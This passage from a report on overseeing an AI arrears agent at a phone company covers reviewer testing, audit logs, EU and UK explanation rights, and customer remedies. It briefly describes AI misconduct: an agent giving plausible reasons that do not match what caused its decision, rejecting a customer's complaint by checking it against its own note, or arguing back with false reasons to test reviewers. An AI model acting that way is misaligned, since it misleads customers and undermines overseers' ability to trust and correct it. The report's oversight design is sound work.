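Two such clerks who agreed on 95% of cases would have a kappa of only 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa measures only whether they judge cases alike, so even clerks with a high kappa may both be wrong.

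These measures don't depend on knowing the right answer, but to find out how many errors the clerks catch, the company has to give them some cases where it already knows the agent's proposal is wrong.

### A test with 50 inserted errors

Suppose the company inserts 50 wrong proposals into the clerks' queue and the clerks cancel 35. Their *detection rate* is 70%. With only 50 cases, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

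If 42 of the month's 840 serious acts are wrong, a detection rate of 70% means that the clerks stop about 29 and the other 13 reach customers. At the low end of the interval for the detection rate, 18 would reach customers, and at the high end, eight would. The test can't rank individual clerks, because one who caught nine out of 13 could have a true detection rate from about 42% to 87%.

The company should also count the correct proposals that clerks cancel, since a clerk who cancelled everything would catch all 50 errors. And it should break the result down by kind of error, as in this invented example.

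| Inserted error | Cases | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has paid, but the payment is unmatched | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| The agent misread the customer's message | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| The agent used a note from another customer's case | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The overall catch rate of 70% applies to the real queue only if the real errors come in the same proportions as in the test. Once a better query removes the payment errors, the clerks will face mostly the other two kinds, of which they caught 17 out of 30, or 57%. There would be fewer wrong acts, but the clerks would catch a smaller share of them, so a company that kept using 70% would overestimate how well its safeguard works.

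Inserted errors can also be too easy to catch, because the person who invents them thinks of known failures and tends to leave clear traces. The company should base some of them on mistakes it discovered only after a customer complained, since a reviewer has already missed those.

### What a second reviewer adds

According to the EDPS, two people can review a decision in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. The EDPS's checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects.

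If two clerks each miss 30% of the errors, and their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If an objection from either clerk stops the act, about four of the 42 wrong acts would reach customers, down from 13 with one clerk.

Misses are often not independent, because the clerks have the same training and look at the same screen. Suppose the screen doesn't reveal 20% of the errors, for instance because a relative paid the bill from an account in another name. Each clerk must then catch 87.5% of the visible errors to reach 70% overall. Together they miss all the hidden errors and 1.6% of the visible ones, or about 21% of the total. About nine wrong acts reach customers, so the second clerk has helped four people instead of the nine expected if misses were independent.

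The company can measure this by giving both clerks the same 50 errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss four or five of the same errors. If they both miss the same 11, most of the problem lies in what they can see, and a third clerk would help very little.

Having the clerks work in sequence takes less work, because the second clerk sees only the cases the first approved. But each knows that the other also checks those cases, so each may leave the hard work to the other. Giving the second clerk a different job helps. She could telephone the customer, or search the bank's records by amount and date instead of by name, which might find the relative's payment.

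Having a second clerk review all 240 suspensions would take another 40 hours a month. If about 12 suspensions are wrong, she would stop two or three that the first clerk had missed, or only one if they shared the blind spot above. She would also roughly double the number of correct suspensions that the company cancels. It seems better to have her review only the most serious cases, such as customers who mention a medical alarm or a carer, and to spend the remaining hours improving the screen.

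### Inserting test cases safely

In airport X-ray screening, software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted each one. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Under its checklist, organisations should insert anomalies only when this does not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance.

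The phone company should never put a false entry in a real customer's file, since a clerk who missed it would cut off a real phone. It could proceed as follows:

1. Someone outside the clerks' team invents customers, complete with bills, bank entries and messages, and records the right answer for each.
2. The network controls, the credit bureau connection and the email system each get a list of the invented accounts and discard any order that concerns them.
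3. The company checks this block by deliberately approving a few test orders.
4. Software adds the cases to the queue at random times, in the same format as real ones.
5. The clerk finds out soon after each decision that the case was a test and whether she was right.

The company has to allow extra time for the tests so that real customers do not get shorter reviews. It should also tell the clerks that it will test them, but not when. Their scores are personal data, and hiding the testing from them would damage the trust that makes people report mistakes.

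Too many inserted errors would distort the result. If the company added all 50 in one month, the share of wrong proposals in the queue would rise from 5% to about 10%, and the clerks would probably become more suspicious. Adding ten a month would raise the share only to about 6%, but the test would take five months, and the company might change the agent's model in the meantime. It could run a larger test before launch and insert a few errors each month afterwards.

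The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information when a human disagrees with the AI. It is unclear who receives that information. If the system is meant to argue back with false reasons to see whether the reviewer gives in, this would be a sensible extra test for an agent that can produce persuasive text.

### Results that should stop the agent

The company should set its limits before it sees any results. The share of all serious acts that are wrong and still reach customers is *e*(1 − *d*). With the figures above, this is 5% × 30% = 1.5%.

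In the impact assessment, a likelihood of 1% or more was level 3, so the clerks' review does not yet lower the score. To get below 1%, the clerks would have to catch more than 80% of the agent's errors, or its error rate would have to fall below about 3.3%. A cautious company would use the bottom of the confidence interval for the clerks' catch rate, 56%, which puts the likelihood at 2.2%.

| Result | Response |
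|---|---|
| A test order reaches the network or the bureau | Stop the tests and the agent's serious acts until the block works |
| Wrong acts reach customers more often than the limit allows | Clerks prepare reports and suspensions by hand until a new test succeeds |
| Clerks miss most errors of one kind | Stop the acts that this kind of error can cause, change the screen and test again |
| Clerks correctly cancel far more than 5% of proposals | Stop the agent and repair it |

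The last response reflects the EDPS's view that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not fit for production, even if the reviewers are doing their job well. The ICO likewise expects organisations to deal with the cause of grave or frequent mistakes immediately and to suspend the system if necessary. On that view, the phone company should repair its payment query before it hires a second clerk.

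Reminders can continue during a stoppage, but the company needs enough trained people to take over the rest of the work. The ICO's toolkit suggests agreeing in advance how long the manual arrangement would last.

### What to keep as proof

If reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO warns, their decisions may count as solely automated. For each case, the company should keep the following:

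- the records that were on the clerk's screen, or a reference that can reproduce them;
- the facts she entered before she saw the agent's proposal;
- the proposal, and the version of the agent that produced it;
- her decision, her reason and the time.

The second item is probably the best evidence, because she could not have copied it from the agent. For the tests, the company should keep the correct answers, the results for each kind of error, the limits it set beforehand and a record of whatever it changed as a result. A file with only good results would be less convincing than one that includes a bad result and a dated record of how the company fixed the problem.

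These records may be needed years later. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated driver deactivations, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation covered Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022, so some of the decisions were about eight years old. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

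The GDPR does not let the company keep every customer's messages for eight years in case they are needed. The company could delete the messages on its normal schedule and keep the clerk's entries, decision and reason under a case number. The test files are easier to keep because the customers in them are invented.

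## Explaining, reviewing and reversing an agent's decisions

The clerks will miss some wrong decisions, and where the agent decides alone, no clerk reviews its decisions. The customer then has to find out what happened, give her side and reach a person who can correct the decision. The laws differ in how much they help her do this.

### What the company owes the customer

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets an EU customer obtain human intervention, express her view and contest an automated decision, but it doesn't mention an explanation. Her right to one comes from Article 15(1)(h), which lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision and about its expected consequences. The company must give a general description of both in advance, usually in its privacy notice, but she gets an explanation of her own case only if she asks.

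In the UK, people should not have to ask for information about an automated decision, because Article 22C requires the company to give it to them. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), a draft chapter, lists three points at which a company must inform people: when it collects their data, when they ask for it, and when it makes an automated decision. The ICO does not accept a repeat of the privacy notice as the information about a decision. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The company should tell the applicant at the same time how to challenge the result.

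In California, consumers will be able to ask how a business used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) with respect to them, according to Francis and Gluck. They can appeal to a person only if the business has chosen to offer appeals instead of an opt-out.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. The right covers decisions based on the system's output, even if a person made the final decision.

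| Law | Explanation | Human review | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | On request | Yes | Solely automated, with significant effects |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Without a request | Yes | Solely automated, with significant effects |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | On request | Only if the business offers appeals | Significant decisions made with ADMT |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request | No | Significant decisions that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, based on most Annex III systems |

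It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties in a different chapter, but Article 86 applies only if a system is high-risk.

If a clerk at the EU phone company genuinely decides each suspension, the decision is no longer automated, and the customer loses her rights under Article 22(3). She can still see her data and have errors in it corrected. The company would be wise to offer her a review anyway, because the clerks will miss some errors.

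### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's main ruling on explanations also involved a mobile-phone company. An Austrian operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind her score. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. D&B had given her a score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying that D&B had already done enough.

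CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought that D&B should disclose at least the following:

- the data about CK that it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had given her indicated that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

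In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the Vienna court's question about what the law required, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h). The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give this explanation even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

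They based this on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who does not know why she was refused cannot contest the decision effectively. She may also need the information to have data corrected or erased, or to claim compensation.

Under the judgment, CK gets less than the expert proposed, because the GDPR does not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm. But she can use the general right of access to obtain the credit profile that the operator received. D&B would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had told her about.

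The CJEU held that if the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

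The phone company should therefore make sure its contract with the model's supplier lets it give technical details to a regulator. The company will rarely need to provide them, because an explanation of a suspension depends mostly on which payments the agent looked for and what it found. UK courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

Enforcing this right can also be slow. CK won her case in 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have the ruling enforced.

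### Recording what the agent did

The company needs a detailed record of what the arrears agent did, for its own use, from which it can write the customer a short account. A credit agency can describe one formula that it applies to everybody, but the arrears agent may handle two similar accounts differently, so a description of how it usually works would not explain what it did in this customer's case. A transcript of all 20 steps would not count as an explanation under the CJEU's test either.

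The ICO wants an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors the system considered at each. For an agent, that means recording at least the entries below.

| Log entry | In the case of the customer who paid by bank transfer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | The payment query in use since 1 February |
| Each tool call, with its exact terms and result | Card and direct debit payments searched; none found |
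| Notes retrieved from memory | "First instalment missed" |
| Actions available at each decision point, and the one chosen | Remind, offer new terms or report; the agent reported |
| Automatic checks and their results | No unanswered message; suspension allowed |
| Orders sent, with reference numbers | One report to the bureau, one order to the network |

The second row shows the error. If the log had recorded only "payment search: no result", nobody could have known that the search left out bank transfers. The last row lists what the company has to reverse.

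Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Running the case again cannot replace a log, because the agent may take another path and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. But repeated runs can help answer the CJEU's question about what would have changed the result. Suppose the company reruns the case 50 times, with the tools disconnected so that nothing happens to a real account, and the agent chooses suspension 46 times. If the company adds the bank transfer and the agent never chooses suspension, the missing payment clearly mattered. If it removes the customer's message about her reduced hours and the agent chooses suspension 41 times, the difference could easily be chance, so the company should not tell her that the message affected the decision.

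Fixed rules let a company say with more certainty what would have changed a decision. If ordinary code blocks every suspension on an account with nothing overdue, the company can tell the customer that her line would have stayed on if it had found her payment.

### Why the agent's own reasons are not enough

If the company asked the agent why it suspended her, the language model would produce plausible text, as it does for any other question, but nothing guarantees that the text would match what caused the decision. If the model gives its reasons afterwards, it is working from the log, much as an outsider would. Reasons it wrote before acting are better evidence, but they may still leave out something that influenced it, such as a note from another case.

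The agent might write that it suspended the line because the customer had "repeatedly failed to engage". To check this, the company can look in the log for messages she sent and rerun the case with more replies from her. If the agent still suspends the line just as often, her supposed silence was probably not the reason.

D&B's explanation had a similar problem, although no language model was involved. Equal weighting sounded like a reason, but it did not account for the refusal. The CJEU requires an explanation of what was "actually applied", so a merely plausible explanation is not enough, whether a person or software wrote it.

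### How much to keep

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contains a lot of personal data, including what customers wrote about their health and jobs. The GDPR requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The AEPD's list of measures for agents includes both traceability and strict retention periods, so a company has to provide both.

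The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the company can delete most of the detail soon after a case ends without a serious act. It has to log all 12,000 of the month's cases, since it cannot tell in advance which cases will involve a serious act. But at most 840 cases (7%) end in a report or a suspension, and adding 300 refused payment plans brings the share to under 10%.

For the rest, the company could keep the full record until the usual time for complaints has passed, and then keep only the entries in the table above. The record can refer to the billing system instead of copying its data. The company should not delete anything from the record while a complaint is open. It needs the text and dates of each version of the payment query to trace a fault, and it can keep them for years because they contain no personal data.

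### From complaint to remedy

Suppose the phone company is in the UK and lets its agent suspend lines on its own. The customer paid her instalment by bank transfer on 30 April, a day early. The agent reported her on 5 May and blocked her outgoing calls on 19 May. The notice she receives could read: "We found no payment of the instalment due on 1 May. We searched card and direct debit payments up to 18 May. If you paid another way, reply to this message and a person will check today." She can see at once that the agent did not search bank transfers, which she could not tell from a notice that only described her account as overdue.

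She replies that she has paid and attaches a bank statement. She doesn't mention Article 22C or ask for human intervention, and she shouldn't have to. The ICO recognises that people may exercise all their rights together whenever they challenge a decision. Her reply goes to the inbox that the agent reads, so ordinary code should send a person every reply to a suspension notice. Otherwise, the agent could interpret her complaint, check it against its own note that she missed the instalment, and reject it.

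The reviewer needs the same training, authority and access to the facts as a clerk who approves suspensions. The ICO also wants her to consider any new evidence from the customer. She should start with that evidence, because the customer disputes the agent's records. If a clerk approved the original suspension, someone else should review it.

1. **Restore the line first.** The company reconnects her while it checks. If she turns out to owe the money, it can suspend her again next week.
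2. **Find the payment.** The reviewer searches the bank's records by amount and date, finds the transfer and matches it to her account.
3. **Undo the consequences.** She cancels any late fee, reinstates the payment plan and deletes the agent's note. If the note stayed in memory, the agent might refuse the customer more time next year because of it.
4. **Correct the credit record.** The company withdraws the report and later checks that the bureau has removed it. The GDPR and UK GDPR require a controller to pass corrections on to those who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The bureau has the same duty towards lenders who have already received the wrong information.
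5. **Tell her what happened.** The reply explains the error, lists the corrections and says how she can claim for any loss. A letter confirming that she had paid may help if a lender has turned her down.

The company must act without undue delay and within a month, which it can extend by two months for a complex request. That is too long for a customer who has paid and needs her phone line back the same day, so "without undue delay" should mean about a day in this case. A separate UK regime for data protection complaints began on 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The National Law Review reports that companies must acknowledge such complaints within 30 days.

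The company should also record when the complaint arrived, what it did in response and how the matter ended, as the ICO advises in guidance summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on addressing data protection complaints*. Recording the cause as well lets the company find other complaints that share it.

### Finding others with the same problem

The faulty query went live on 1 February, and the complaint arrives in late May. If the query causes nine wrong suspensions a month, about 36 customers have lost their lines by then. If six of them complained, the other 30 are still waiting for a correction, and the company has a duty to correct data it knows to be wrong even if nobody asks.

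The company should stop the suspensions and reports that depend on the query, then list every customer the agent reported, suspended, charged or refused since 1 February. A new search of the bank's records will show which of them had paid. Some will have paid twice to get their phones back, and the company owes them a refund. Others will have left for another provider, but the wrong entry may still be on their credit record. The company should then add the case to the tests it runs before each update.

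The ICO advises companies to monitor the results of reviews, because the system may have a fault if reviewers often change its decisions. The share of challenged decisions that are overturned may be higher than the agent's overall error rate, since people with good grounds are more likely to complain. For example, reviewers could overturn nine of 84 challenged decisions (11%) even if the agent's error rate is 5%.

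### Whether review can replace approval

Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the UK reform, then a bill, would remove the right to human involvement in significant decisions except those using special categories of data. People would have to rely on safeguards that apply after a decision is made. How well these safeguards work depends largely on how many people use them.

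Health insurance gives some idea of how often people appeal and how often they succeed. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. Those refusals were not all automated, and patients often have a doctor to help them, so the rate for phone customers could be quite different. Some of the refusals that nobody appealed were surely wrong too, though the high reversal rate does not mean that most were.

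People may also have no way to appeal. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that employers using automated recruitment do not consistently make sure candidates can challenge decisions. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but this figure does not show how many would complain about such a decision.

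The next table compares the options for the month's 840 reports and suspensions, 42 of which were wrong. It assumes that clerks catch 70% of errors in ten-minute reviews. It also assumes that, without prior approval, customers challenge 84 decisions, including nine of the 42 wrong ones, and that each challenge takes 20 minutes and every justified one succeeds.

| Option | Hours a month | Wrong acts prevented | Corrected afterwards | Never corrected |
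|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval only | 140 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| Review on request only | 28 | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Both | About 166 | 29 | About 3 | About 10 |

Review on request takes a fifth as much time as prior approval. It also takes less time for each error it deals with, about three hours compared with nearly five, because customers with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review. But it leaves more than twice as many errors in place, and even the nine customers who succeed have already lost their phones or had a false report on their record. If a customer loses a job or a mortgage in the meantime, reversing the decision may not restore it.

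There is good reason to have both clerks and review, because review lets the customer correct misreadings that even more clerks would miss. She knows what she meant in her message and why she needs the phone. Misread messages were among the errors that clerks in the earlier example caught least often.

If a UK company has enough staff time to require prior approval for only one of the two acts, it should probably choose credit reports, even though they would take 100 hours a month and suspensions only 40. A suspended customer notices within a day that she cannot make calls, and the company can reconnect her in minutes. A customer who misses or misunderstands the notice about a credit report may not learn of the report until a lender turns her down.
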